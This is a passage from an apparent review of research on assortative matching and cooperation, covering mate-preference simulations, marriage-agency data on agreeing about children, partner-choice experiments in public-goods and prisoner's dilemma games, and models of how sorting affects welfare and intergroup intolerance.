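| 3 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 0.88 |

All children of same-height couples prefer partners of their own height, while half the children of mixed-height couples prefer the other height. The group that prefers the other height therefore halves each generation.

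Harper and Zietsch simulated a more realistic version with an initial population of 300 over 100 generations. Each simulated person had ten traits and judged partners on one to ten of them, depending on the simulation. Forty gene locations determined each trait, and forty others determined the person's ideal value of that trait in a partner. People formed exclusive pairs based on how well each matched the other's ideals, and siblings could not pair. At the start, traits and ideals were unrelated.

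Over the second half of the simulation, the average correlation between having a trait and preferring it ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 across versions, and the average correlation between partners' traits ranged from 0.38 to 0.95. Similar patterns appeared when some traits led to more children. When the researchers assigned preferences at random instead of letting children inherit them, neither correlation emerged.

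These preferences are hard to classify because people don't share a ranking of partners, but they don't compare partners with themselves either. Researchers who recorded choices in the later generations would find that most people favoured their own kind, and might well conclude that they wanted similarity.

The simulation produces higher correlations than in reality because genes alone determine everything in it and nobody misjudges a partner. Harper and Zietsch report correlations among real couples of about 0.2 for height and 0.1 for personality. Spouses are often more alike in their social attitudes than in height, although height is more heritable, so inheritance cannot be the only cause of their similarity. If people began to pair at random, the link between traits and tastes could fade within a few generations.

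### Agreeing about children

Most of the traits in these studies, such as age and race, give little information about how partners will treat each other. Inoue, Ishihata and Otani (2026) studied more informative traits in *Marital Sorting on Pre-Marital Preferences for Household Behavior*. They used data from IBJ, a Japanese marriage agency that accounted for about 3.3% of the country's new marriages in 2024. Before meeting anyone, clients state whether they want children and how they would like to divide childcare and housework. Spouses therefore cannot have influenced each other's answers, as they can in surveys of married people.

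The researchers measured sorting on twelve traits at once, which separates sorting on one trait from sorting on correlated traits. Couples were alike in all twelve. Sorting was strongest on age, then on the wish for children, ahead of education. People who wanted children also tended to match with people willing to look after children.

The agency records each stage from the first request for a meeting to the engagement. In 2024, the average male client was involved in about 120 requests, 2.3 trial relationships, 0.2 exclusive ones and 0.1 engagements. The requests already showed sorting by age and income, but sorting by the wish for children appeared only in serious relationships. By then both partners had met and agreed to continue several times, so a lack of meetings probably didn't cause it. Couples who disagreed about children seem to have split up before that stage, much as cooperators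 leave defectors in models of conditional dissociation.

Inoue and colleagues also relate the strength of this sorting to how couples decide whether to have a child. Suppose having a child is worth 2 to someone who wants one and −1 to someone who doesn't.

| How couples decide | Total for two like couples | Total for two mixed couples | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do what is best for the two of them together | 4 | 2 | 2 |
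| Either partner can refuse | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first row, mixed couples have children, and each couple gains 2 − 1 = 1. In the second row, the reluctant partner refuses. Couples lose more by disagreeing when either partner can refuse, so people have more reason to find someone who agrees with them. Inoue and colleagues regard the strong sorting in their data as a sign that partners can refuse, but people might also sort strongly because they ask about children early in a serious relationship.

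The agency's clients are older and better educated than most people who marry in Japan, and they pay to find a spouse, so they may be unusually careful to check that a partner wants the same things.

### From spouses and friends to partners in games

People who disagree about children would each prefer a partner who shares their view, so the situation creates a horizontal preference. The prisoner's dilemma creates a vertical preference, because everyone does better with a cooperator. Evidence that people choose partners who are similar on matters couples have to agree about therefore does not show that defectors want other defectors.

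None of these studies measures whether partners are equally cooperative. Personality is probably the closest trait, and Harper and Zietsch give a correlation of about 0.1 for it, far lower than those for age or education. If sorting by cooperativeness were equally weak, σ would be about 0.1, well below the 1/4 or 1/3 required for cooperation to get started in the running example.

Sorting on visible traits would make partners only slightly more alike in behaviour unless those traits predicted behaviour well. Suppose the correlation between spouses' education is 0.60, as in Boston and San Diego, and the correlation between a person's education and their cooperativeness is 0.3. If couples sort only on education, the correlation between spouses' cooperativeness is 0.3 × 0.60 × 0.3, or about 0.05.

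Marriage also differs from friendship because it is usually exclusive, so people compete for the best spouses. A popular student can have many friends, which makes it easier for everyone to have the friends they want. Many business relationships are more like friendships, since an honest supplier can serve many customers, including dishonest ones. A shared preference for good partners should therefore sort spouses more strongly than friends or trading partners.

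The dating site and the marriage agency also bring together people who are looking for a partner and can refuse one. Alger and Weibull's assumption that nobody chooses a partner may be more accurate for employees whose manager assigns them to a team, because they aren't looking for partners and can't refuse the ones they get.

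## Experiments in which players choose their partners

Experimenters can observe how cooperative people are and whom else they could have chosen, which records of couples and friends rarely show. Choosing partners may raise cooperation because cooperators find one another, or because everyone has to cooperate to be wanted as a partner. Experimenters can help separate these two effects by putting similar people together without giving them a choice.

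### Sorting people who have no choice

Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, studied sorting by itself with 231 students in St. Gallen. Groups of three played a public-goods game in which each student had 20 tokens and could contribute any number. Each contributed token paid 0.6 to every member, so it cost the giver 0.4 and gave the other two a total of 1.2. Each member would earn 36 if all three contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

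Everyone first played a single round. In the sorted sessions, the researchers then put the three highest contributors together, then the next three, and so on. They told the students about the sorting and what their new partners had contributed, and each group played ten more rounds. The students had not known that their first contribution would affect their group, so they had no reason to change it to get better partners. Other sessions used random groups.

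| Average contribution out of 20 | Sorted groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Most cooperative third | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Least cooperative third (worked out from the other rows) | about 8 | about 5 |
| All groups | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The researchers ranked the random groups by their contributions over the ten rounds, so the first row compares sorted cooperators with the random groups that contributed the most. The sorted cooperators still contributed significantly more. The difference in the bottom third was not statistically significant.

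Regrouping players raised the overall average contribution by 4.4 tokens because people adapted to their partners. Many people are conditional cooperators, who stop contributing when they meet free riders. If everyone contributed a fixed amount regardless of their partners, like the hard-wired players in Bergstrom's model, regrouping them could not have changed the average.

Even the free riders cooperated with one another. They had contributed 0.8 tokens on average in the first game, but they contributed about ten times as much once they were grouped together. Gächter and Thöni suggest that the free riders saw nobody to exploit and realised that they had to cooperate to earn anything. Their cooperation collapsed by the final round, when it could no longer influence anyone. In the most cooperative groups, the median contribution in that round was still 20 tokens.

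In another part of the experiment, students could pay to punish others in their group by reducing their income. This option raised contributions in random groups to 16.4. The top sorted groups contributed as much without it as the best random groups did with it, and they avoided the cost of punishing.

Gächter and Thöni cite a 1999 experiment in which Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds and found no effect. Contributions in a repeated game may be a poor guide to character, since selfish people also have reason to cooperate until near the end. More recently, *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* classified people as selfish or prosocial by their choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, then had them play a repeated version in selfish, prosocial or mixed groups. Pairing prosocial people together had a strong and lasting effect.

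### Sorting people by their record

In *The rise of cooperation in correlated matching prisoners dilemma*, Yang, Yue and Yu (2007) matched players who had behaved similarly in earlier rounds. The players could not pick a partner, but they could influence whom they met by cooperating more, so the experiment combined sorting with an incentive to cooperate.

When players were matched by a weighted history of their moves, some groups cooperated much more than randomly matched groups, while others settled on defection even more firmly than the random groups did. A fixed σ would not produce both outcomes in the running prisoner's dilemma example, because each value of σ leads to a single mixture of cooperators and defectors. But matching by record cannot give a lone cooperator a similar partner, so σ depends on how many people already cooperate. As with Bergstrom's imperfect labels, a population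 may need enough cooperators at the start to reach the cooperative outcome.

*Cooperation in an Assortative Matching Prisoners Dilemma Experiment with Pro-Social Dummies* (2019) added programmed cooperators to groups in which players were matched by a weighted history of their past behaviour. Cooperation was higher than under either random matching or the same matching rule without the programmed cooperators. This supports the idea that sorting by behaviour can sustain cooperation more easily than it can start it.

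### Letting players choose

In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) let players say whom they wanted in their group. The first group to form contributed the most, and each later group contributed less than the one before it. The process also gave players a strong incentive to contribute more.

As with meritocratic matching, some people may have contributed only to get into a good group. These players should stop contributing in the last round, when there is no future group to join. Page and colleagues compared behaviour in the middle of the game with behaviour at the end, and concluded that most players were conditional cooperators and a minority cared only about money.

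Other experiments let people change individual partners in a network, where each player is linked to several others and plays with all of them. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links frequently. Players tended to drop defectors and link to cooperators. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), 800 people took part.

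Players in that experiment could make or break links only with people selected at random, and nobody could refuse a new link. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave players much more control. Each game had 24 players, who started with five partners each and played 12 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone could see everyone else's moves from the last five rounds. Players could end any of their links on their own, but a new link needed the consent of both players.

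The researchers varied how often players could change partners and how many changes they could make. When players could make changes after every round or every third round, between 80% and 100% of them cooperated for most of the game. Cooperation declined steadily in networks that could not change. Even one change every three rounds significantly increased cooperation, and further changes had smaller effects. Near the end of the game, cooperation in the changing networks fell as low as in the fixed ones.

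Rand and colleagues had found no significant increase in cooperation when players could change links only rarely, which seemed to support theories in which partner choice raises cooperation only when links change faster than a critical rate. Wang and colleagues found no such threshold. They attribute the larger effects in their experiment to players' freedom to choose whom to approach and whom to reject.

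### Cooperation before sorting

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, cooperation was already higher at the start of games with frequent partner changes. Nobody had changed partners yet, so cooperators could not have grouped together. Players must have behaved differently because they expected to choose and be chosen. They were also well practiced, since 108 people filled the 2,256 places in 94 games, an average of about 21 games each.

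The structure of the networks supports the same conclusion. When players could make three or five changes after every round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. A complete network has no sorting, because each player plays with all the others, yet cooperation in these games stayed high until near the end.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* provides further evidence that incentives matter. In relatively fixed networks, people copied both cooperation and selfishness from their neighbours. In more fluid networks, they still copied selfishness, but they were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Someone who wants to attract new partners has a reason to cooperate even if their current partners do not.

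Selfish people could respond to such incentives by cooperating only to keep good partners, so partner choice could produce cooperation even if everyone were selfish. But prosocial people may respond more, or may attract and keep better partners because they are more cooperative. In the latter case, partner choice could also favour their preferences over selfish ones. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* contrasts these explanations.

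### When people cut ties

In Wang and colleagues' original game, only 10% of the changes players made were deletions. Cooperators rarely dropped a defector, and they accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals when changes were possible after every round. The researchers suspected that the payoffs caused this behavior, so they ran 12 more games with different payoffs.

| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
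|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Defector with a defector | 1 | −1 |
| Deletions as a share of all changes | 10% | 22% |

With the original payoffs, a cooperator with one change to make could save 1 by dropping a defector or gain 4 by adding a cooperator, so adding was better. With the modified payoffs, dropping a defector saved 5 and became the better move. Cooperation rose and lasted longer. In seven of nine games, it exceeded 90% in 9 of the 12 rounds. As defection spread towards the end, cooperators separated themselves from defectors, which they had mostly failed to do before.

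So sorting helped protect cooperation late in the game, though it could not explain the high level at the start. With the original payoffs, cooperators who met a few defectors often began to defect instead of cutting those links, and defection spread.

The models of leaving a bad partner assume that a player has only one partner at a time, so staying with a defector means giving up the chance of a cooperator. In a network, people can have links to both. A cooperator in the running game still earns 2 from a defector, so if payoffs added up across links and having no link earned nothing, a cooperator would have no reason to cut a link to a defector. Leaving should therefore sort people more strongly when relationships are exclusive or when a bad partner is worse than no partner.

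### Did defectors want other defectors?

Wang and colleagues measured sorting by comparing how common each kind of link was with how common it would be by chance. Links between cooperators were more common than expected by chance and links between cooperators and defectors were less common, but links between defectors were about as common as expected.

For example, suppose that half the players cooperate. If links formed at random, 25% would be between cooperators, 50% would be mixed and 25% would be between defectors. If the actual shares are 35%, 40% and 25%, then 64% of cooperators' partners cooperate, compared with 44% of defectors' partners, and σ is about 0.19. Cooperators also have more partners, because they hold 55% of the ends of links. If everyone had the same number of partners, extra links between cooperators would require equally many extra links between defectors. The pattern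 in the experiment therefore implies that cooperators gained partners and that a larger share of their partners cooperated.

This fits a shared preference for cooperators, but defectors' proposals fit it less well. Defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a link to another defector (0.24) as to a cooperator (0.10), even though they earned 7 from a cooperator and only 1 from a defector.

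A refused proposal used up one of the player's changes, which gave defectors a reason to avoid people who might turn them down. But the risk of refusal alone should not have stopped them from proposing to cooperators. With a 40% chance of acceptance, proposing to a cooperator was worth 2.8 per round on average, while proposing to a defector was worth 1 at most. Defectors may have underestimated their chances of acceptance, or expected a cooperator to start defecting once linked to them. Some may have preferred players who behaved as they did, but this can't be determined from the proposals alone.

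### What players need to know

Players need information to choose partners by past behaviour, but experiments disagree about whether knowing others' reputations raises cooperation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports an experiment with 2,675 participants that varied both whether links could change and how much players knew about others' reputations. Reputation affected whom people chose, but only the ability to change links raised cooperation. Nectunt's *Dynamic Networks & Reputation*, a research project's account of another repeated prisoner's dilemma on a changing network, concludes instead that reputation is what fosters cooperation.

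In *Cooperation and punishment mechanisms in uncertain and dynamic social networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues found that uncertainty about reputations significantly reduced cooperation, while faster changes in the network had only a secondary effect. When players were unsure of someone's reputation, they were more lenient in proposing and removing links, which made it harder for groups of cooperators to form.

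Part of the disagreement may come from treating missing reputations and unreliable ones as the same thing. Players who know nothing about strangers can still leave a partner who has just defected, as in the models of leaving, but they have less reason to leave if they are unsure whether the partner really defected. If this is right, leaving can work without public reputations, but cooperators need reliable reputations to find one another in advance.

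Judging character from behaviour may also be less automatic than in Frank's account. In *Children's Trait Inference and Partner Choice in a Cooperative Game* (Schlingloff‐Nemecz, Stavans and colleagues, 2025), 436 children aged 5 to 10 and 71 adults watched animated characters who differed in helpfulness and skill, then chose whom to play with. The results suggest that people who understand what a character does may not naturally infer its traits, and that whether they do depends on learning and on the task.

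Evidence that people cooperate to advertise their character has also weakened. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study of that name. The attempt, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, failed, but it did not test whether people can choose good partners when they see how potential partners behave.

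### Labels that say nothing about behaviour

To test whether people prefer partners like themselves, experimenters can give them labels that have no direct connection to cooperation. Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024), in *Social Identity in Network Formation*, divided 384 participants into societies of 12. They gave half of each society one label and half the other, based on which of two works by Bach each person preferred. People with the same label chatted online for ten minutes, and then everyone played 25 rounds of a public-goods game with the partners in their network.

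When considering a stranger, participants saw only the person's label and ID number. When deciding whether to keep a partner, they also saw that partner's contribution in the last round. They strongly favoured strangers with their own label, though less so as the game went on. The payoffs did not depend on the labels, so this is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people choose partners for similarity itself.

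Participants may also have linked to people with their own label because they expected those people to treat them better. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a shared identity increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. The label could also have helped people coordinate. Having five partners was usually most profitable, and each person shared a label with exactly five others. If everyone linked only to people with their own label, they would all have five partners without having to discuss it.

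Willingness to pay for a similar partner would be stronger evidence of a preference. According to Chen and colleagues, Currarini and Mengel found in 2016 that people were more likely to pay to be matched with their own group than with the other group. But people might pay because they expect better treatment from their own group, so even this result does not show a preference for similarity itself. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment in which participants had both a group identity and a monetary identity, and the monetary identity had more influence on whom they linked to.

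The researchers also varied how often links could change. In each round, a pair had either a 30% or an 80% chance of being able to reconsider their link. More frequent opportunities increased segregation, although the researchers had expected them to mix the groups. People tended to drop partners with the other label when opportunities were frequent, but when they were rare, people dropped free riders regardless of label, possibly because they feared being stuck with them.

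The initial network also affected segregation. In some societies, everyone began with links to two people of their own label, and in others, everyone began with links to two people of the other label. The societies that began with same-label links remained more segregated throughout. Opportunity therefore had a lasting effect even among people who could later choose their partners.

These results suggest that people choose partners by their labels when they know little else about them, and by their behaviour when a bad partner could hurt them over many rounds. This fits the evidence on racial preferences, where messages on a dating site gave a very different impression from break-ups among couples.

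### From behaviour to evolving preferences

The experiments sort people by what they do, while the evolutionary models sort them by type. In Wang and colleagues' games, the same person could cooperate in one round and defect in the next. Gächter and Thöni's first game and the prosocial and selfish groups in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* come closer to measuring types, but in both, the researchers formed the groups.

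Participants also arrive with their preferences already formed, and earning more in the experiment does not make those preferences more common. An experiment of 10 to 25 rounds can show that cooperators earn more when they choose their partners. To show that partner choice favours cooperative preferences, researchers would also need evidence that people acquire the preferences of those who do well, through upbringing, imitation or inheritance.

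Most of these experiments also do not begin with a rare type, whereas Alger and Weibull's test of stability does. About 50% to 60% of people in a fixed laboratory group usually cooperate at first. Partner choice may work well from that starting point but still fail to help the first few cooperators in a population of defectors.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020) studied networks, with 1,024 participants in total, in which simple computer programs intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at baseline to 79.4% at the end. This shows that outside influence over who meets whom can change behaviour within one game, but not whether people would become more cooperative elsewhere.

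Being able to choose partners might even make people less helpful in private. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* presents a model in which people who can easily replace a partner have less reason to protect the one they have, so they help less when nobody can see it, although they help more when others can. Wang and colleagues' participants always had an audience, so their high rates of cooperation do not show how they would have treated a partner in private.

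## What sorting does for cooperation and welfare

When cooperators pair off with one another, they earn more, and the defectors they avoid earn less. Sorting affects average earnings by changing who plays with whom and, over time, how many people cooperate. One of these effects can raise average earnings while the other lowers them.

### The same people in different pairs

Suppose half the people in the running prisoner's dilemma example cooperate, half defect, and nobody changes strategy. The average payoff is 4.25 under random matching but only 4 under complete sorting, because two mixed pairs earn more in total than a pair of cooperators and a pair of defectors. For the same reason, the game does not meet Becker's condition for pairing like with like.

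*Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) models workers who do tasks in pairs and differ in how burdensome they find effort. Within a group, the expected number of successful tasks is highest when the two workers who find effort least burdensome pair up, then the next two, and so on. This arrangement also increases total effort.

### When behaviour responds

Now let the more successful type spread, as in Bergstrom's model of hard-wired players.

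| σ | Average payoff if half the people always cooperate | Share of cooperators when behaviour adjusts | Average payoff when behaviour adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4.17 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4.15 | 33% | 3.8 |
| 0.45 | 4.14 | 64% | 4.4 |
| 1/2 | 4.13 | 100% | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 5 |

With fixed behaviour, complete sorting lowers the average payoff by 0.25. When behaviour adjusts, complete sorting raises it by 2, and all of that gain occurs as σ rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If a randomly matched population with equal numbers of each type suddenly became completely sorted, its average payoff would first drop from 4.25 to 4, then climb to 5 as the defectors disappeared.

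In other games, payoffs rise with sorting at a different rate. In the earlier public-good example, where two people contribute to something both enjoy, a σ of 1/4 raises each person's payoff from 32 to 34.1, just over half of the possible gain. *Social dilemmas of sociality due to beneficial and costly contagion* (2022) models people who decide how much contact to have when contact spreads both benefits and harms. In that model, the outcome becomes appreciably more efficient only with a relatively large amount of sorting.

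### Four dilemmas

Nax and Rigos (2015) compare the effects of sorting across four games in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*. They scale the payoffs so that mutual defection yields 0 and defecting against a cooperator yields 1. Mutual cooperation yields r, between 0 and 1, and cooperating with a defector yields a, between −1 and r. On this scale, the running game has r = 1/2 and a = −1/4.

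| Game | Best reply to a defector | Highest total payoff | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Both cooperate | a < 0 and 2r > 1 + a |
| Missing hero dilemma | Defect | One cooperates | a < 0 and 2r < 1 + a |
| Snowdrift game | Cooperate | One cooperates | a > 0 and 2r < 1 + a |
| Underprovision dilemma | Cooperate | Both cooperate | a > 0 and 2r > 1 + a |

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same bank of snow. Each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, but hopes the other will do it. In the missing hero dilemma, it is again best for the pair if one person makes the effort, but that person ends up worse off than if neither had.

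If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

W = rx + (1 − σ)x(1 − x)(1 + a − r)

The first term is the average payoff when everyone meets their own type. The second is the amount that mixed pairs add to or subtract from that average. When 1 + a is greater than r, two mixed pairs earn more in total than one same-type pair of each type, so sorting lowers the average payoff if x stays the same.

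But x does not stay the same. Nax and Rigos prove that the best average payoff at which a population can settle never falls as σ rises. In a stable mixture, cooperators and defectors earn the same amount, which works out as

[σr + (1 − σ)a] / (1 + a − r)

This increases with σ because r is greater than a. Once σ reaches 1 − r, universal cooperation is stable and everyone earns r. Sorting reduces the number of mixed pairs, but the growth in cooperation more than makes up for it.

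The result concerns the best stable outcome, but a population may not reach it. In a prisoner's dilemma with r = 0.8 and a = −0.6, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable when σ is between 0.20 and 0.43. At σ = 0.3, the population moves to full cooperation only if more than 64% of people cooperate initially.

Sorting also cannot raise the average payoff above r in any of these games, because a cooperator never earns more than r and, in a stable mixture, defectors earn no more than cooperators. This holds even in the snowdrift game and the missing hero dilemma, where a mixed pair earns more in total than two cooperators.

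### Voting on how much to sort

Nax and Rigos then let the population decide how strongly to sort. Everyone votes for a higher or lower σ, based only on their latest payoff. People who just received the game's highest payoff vote for more pairs like their own, which means more sorting if their partner acted as they did and less if not. People who just received the lowest payoff vote the opposite way. Between these extremes, the more people earned, the more likely they are to vote for pairs like their own, with an even split at the midpoint. σ moves in the direction that gets more votes, while the more successful behaviour spreads.

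In the running game, exploited cooperators all vote for more sorting and the defectors who exploited them all vote for less, so the votes of these two equally large groups cancel out. About 66% of cooperators with cooperative partners vote for more sorting, compared with 5% of defectors who met other defectors. σ therefore rises only if cooperative pairs outnumber pairs of defectors by about 2.8 to 1.

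In Nax and Rigos's model, the process usually ends with no sorting or complete sorting. They prove this for some of the games and support it with numerical calculations for the rest. Intermediate levels don't last because sorting uses no resources. They suggest that a population might settle at an intermediate level if keeping people sorted used resources.

One way to compare the two end points is to find how large an influx of unsorted people a sorted, cooperative population can absorb. In the running game, if σ changes much more slowly than behaviour, the population returns to full cooperation as long as unsorted defectors make up at most about 54% of the combined population. Faster voting lowers this limit, because σ can fall before cooperation has time to grow.

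The table applies their formulas to one or two examples of each game.

| Game | r | a | Highest possible average | Average without sorting | Average with complete sorting | Where voting tends to lead | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (running game) | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Either, depending on the starting point | 0 or 0.50 |
| Underprovision dilemma | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Complete sorting | 0 |
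| Snowdrift game, high r | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Complete sorting | 0.05 |
| Snowdrift game, low r | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.40 | No sorting | 0.41 |
| Missing hero dilemma | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | No sorting | 0.30 |

In the last two rows, voters reject sorting even though it would eventually raise their average payoff. When r is below 1/2 in the snowdrift game, even cooperators with cooperative partners tend to vote for less sorting, because r is below the midpoint of the possible payoffs. Only cooperators who have met defectors tend to vote for more sorting, and their number shrinks whenever sorting increases.

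These voters are also short-sighted. In a population of defectors playing the running game, about 95% vote against sorting, although a σ above 1/2 would let cooperation spread until everyone earned 5 instead of 3. People who could foresee this might vote differently.

### When partners should do different things

Similarity is a disadvantage when partners do best by taking different roles. In the game that Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull, partners earn nothing unless they choose different actions, in which case the one who chooses A earns a and the one who chooses B earns b. Under random matching, the evolutionarily stable strategy is to choose A with probability a/(a + b). People who use it earn ab/(a + b) on average, which is less than either a or b. With a = 2 and b = 1, they earn 2/3, less than the 1 they would earn if they and their partners always chose different actions and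 they always had the worse role.

The effect of sorting here depends on what people are sorted by. If each person has a fixed action and people are sorted by that action, the average payoff is (1 − σ)ab/(a + b), which falls to zero when sorting is complete. If people are sorted by moral preferences, two people with the same preferences can still take different actions, because each of them randomises.

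| Arrangement, with a = 2 and b = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Complete sorting by action | 0 |
| Random matching | 0.67 |
| Complete sorting by preference, everyone fully Kantian | 0.75 |
| People meet someone who takes the other action whenever possible | 1 |
| A coin toss assigns the roles | 1.5 |

In the fourth row, the population settles with two-thirds choosing A and one-third choosing B. Everyone who chooses B meets someone who chose A and earns 1. Half of those who choose A meet someone who chose B and earn 2, while the other half meet each other and earn nothing. *Evolutionary games and matching rules* (Jensen and Rigos, 2018) shows that for any payoffs there is a matching rule that maximises the average payoff in equilibrium. As this game illustrates, that rule doesn't have to match similar people.

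A coin toss that assigns the roles raises the average to (a + b)/2, which is higher than under any matching rule in the table. Even selfish partners would follow the toss, since someone who switched to the other role would match their partner's action and get nothing. Two people who play repeatedly may not need a coin. Preliminary calculations by Alger and Weibull suggest that full Kantians could choose at random until their choices differed, then take turns in the better role. Over ten rounds, they would average 1.35 per round.

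### Who gains

The explanations for why similar people meet also predict different divisions of the gains. The examples in the table come from earlier sections, and all use the payoffs of the running game.

| Explanation | Average payoff | Payoff of the well matched | Payoff of those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching is given, and business-school graduates recognise their classmates | 3.53 | 4.07 with a classmate | 3 with anyone else |
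| Everyone wants cooperators, and labels are right 90% of the time | 4.76 | 4.94 for cooperators with the right label | 3.14 for cooperators with the wrong label |
| People leave bad partners, and cooperative pairs last 10 rounds | 4.61 | 5 for cooperators in established pairs | 3.2 for cooperators looking for a partner |
| People want their own kind, and half are parochial and half selfish | 4 | 5 for parochial people | 3 for selfish people |

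In the first example, everyone does well with some partners and badly with others, so the gap persists but favours no one in particular. In the second and third, the population has settled at a mixture in which cooperators and defectors earn the same on average. The inequality is among cooperators, some of whom are unlucky in their label or partner. In the last example, parochial people earn more than selfish people, so selfish people become rarer. If they disappeared, the average payoff would reach 5.

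In the second example, a wrong label also hurts a cooperator, who then has to choose among people whom others have rejected, most of whom are defectors. A defector with the wrong label earns about 6.9, more than anyone else.

When partners take unequal roles, one may gain more than the other. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, for example, parochial people accept a split of 8 and 2.

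*Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, by Stallen, Snijder and colleagues, reports experiments suggesting that such inequality is a real concern. Sorting can also lower total welfare when people are unequal. *Pricing group membership* (2020) models groups that provide a public good and charge for entry. People who value the good highly contribute more, so everyone wants to join them. If each additional benefit adds less to a person's well-being than the last, total well-being can be higher when every group has the same average member than when the biggest contributors group together. This total gives no extra weight to equality.

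*Stronger together?* (2024) finds that when a minority makes up less than 25% of a network, stronger homophily among its members makes them less visible across the network and reduces their opportunities. This matters in hiring, for example, because people tend to recommend candidates who resemble them.

The worst-off people may do better when there are several stable matchings. *Evolution and Rawlsian social choice in matching* (2020) studies a marriage market in which couples form and re-form over time. If people with higher payoffs are less likely to experiment, the market eventually settles on a stable matching that gives the worst-off person as much as possible. This process cannot help the worst-off when everyone agrees on who the best partners are, because only one matching is stable.

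### Intolerance between cultures

Sorting by behaviour can also separate people by culture. Bilancini and colleagues study a majority and a minority culture whose members play a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up c so that their partner gains b. The parameter σ measures how strongly people who act alike tend to meet. Anyone who meets a member of the other culture loses d, which the researchers call intolerance. This loss may come from a language barrier, different religious holidays or hostility.

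People in this model cannot select partners by culture or treat the two cultures differently, as in a society with effective anti-discrimination laws. They choose only how to act, but this affects whom they meet. If most of one culture cooperates and most of the other defects, a person who acts unlike most of their own culture will meet people from the other culture more often. Intolerant people therefore have a reason to act like the rest of their own culture.

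An outcome in which one culture cooperates and the other defects is stable if σ is between c/(b + d) and c/(b − d). Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and d = 1, and the majority makes up 60% of the population.

| σ | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Everyone defects |
| 0.25 to 0.28 | Everyone defects, or only one culture cooperates |
| 0.28 to 0.42 | Only one culture cooperates |
| 0.42 to 0.50 | Everyone cooperates, or only one culture does |
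| Above 0.50 | Everyone cooperates |

Without intolerance, everyone would defect when σ is below 1/3 and cooperate when it is above 1/3. Intolerance can therefore raise or lower the average payoff. At σ = 0.30, it raises the average from 0 to 0.86 if the majority culture is the one that cooperates. At σ = 0.35, it lowers the average from 2 to 0.89.

If people cannot get rid of intolerance, the average payoff may be higher when only the majority cooperates than when everyone does. This happens, for example, when b = 2.1, c = 1.2, d = 1 and σ = 0.85, again with a majority of 60%.

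| Stable outcome | Majority's payoff | Minority's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Only the majority cooperates | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The average payoff rises because people from different cultures meet less often, but only the majority benefits, and the minority loses two-thirds of its payoff. Bilancini and colleagues judge outcomes by the sum of payoffs, and they find that the best available policy by that measure may even be to strengthen intolerance. They limit this conclusion to coordination difficulties, such as those caused by differences in language or customs, because hatred would cause large losses of its own. Even so, strengthening intolerance to raise the total would leave the minority worse off unless the majority compensated it.

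When two cultures differ in intolerance, the more intolerant one is likely to cooperate first as sorting (σ) gets stronger. At higher σ, the more tolerant culture also finds cooperation worthwhile, and the more intolerant one may switch to defection to stay apart from the other.

The model holds the sizes of the two cultures fixed. Over a longer period, Bilancini and colleagues expect the cooperating culture to grow and the other to shrink, because cooperating members earn more. They also consider people who enjoy meeting their own culture instead of suffering when they meet the other. The same outcomes would be stable, but meetings between cultures would no longer directly harm the people involved.
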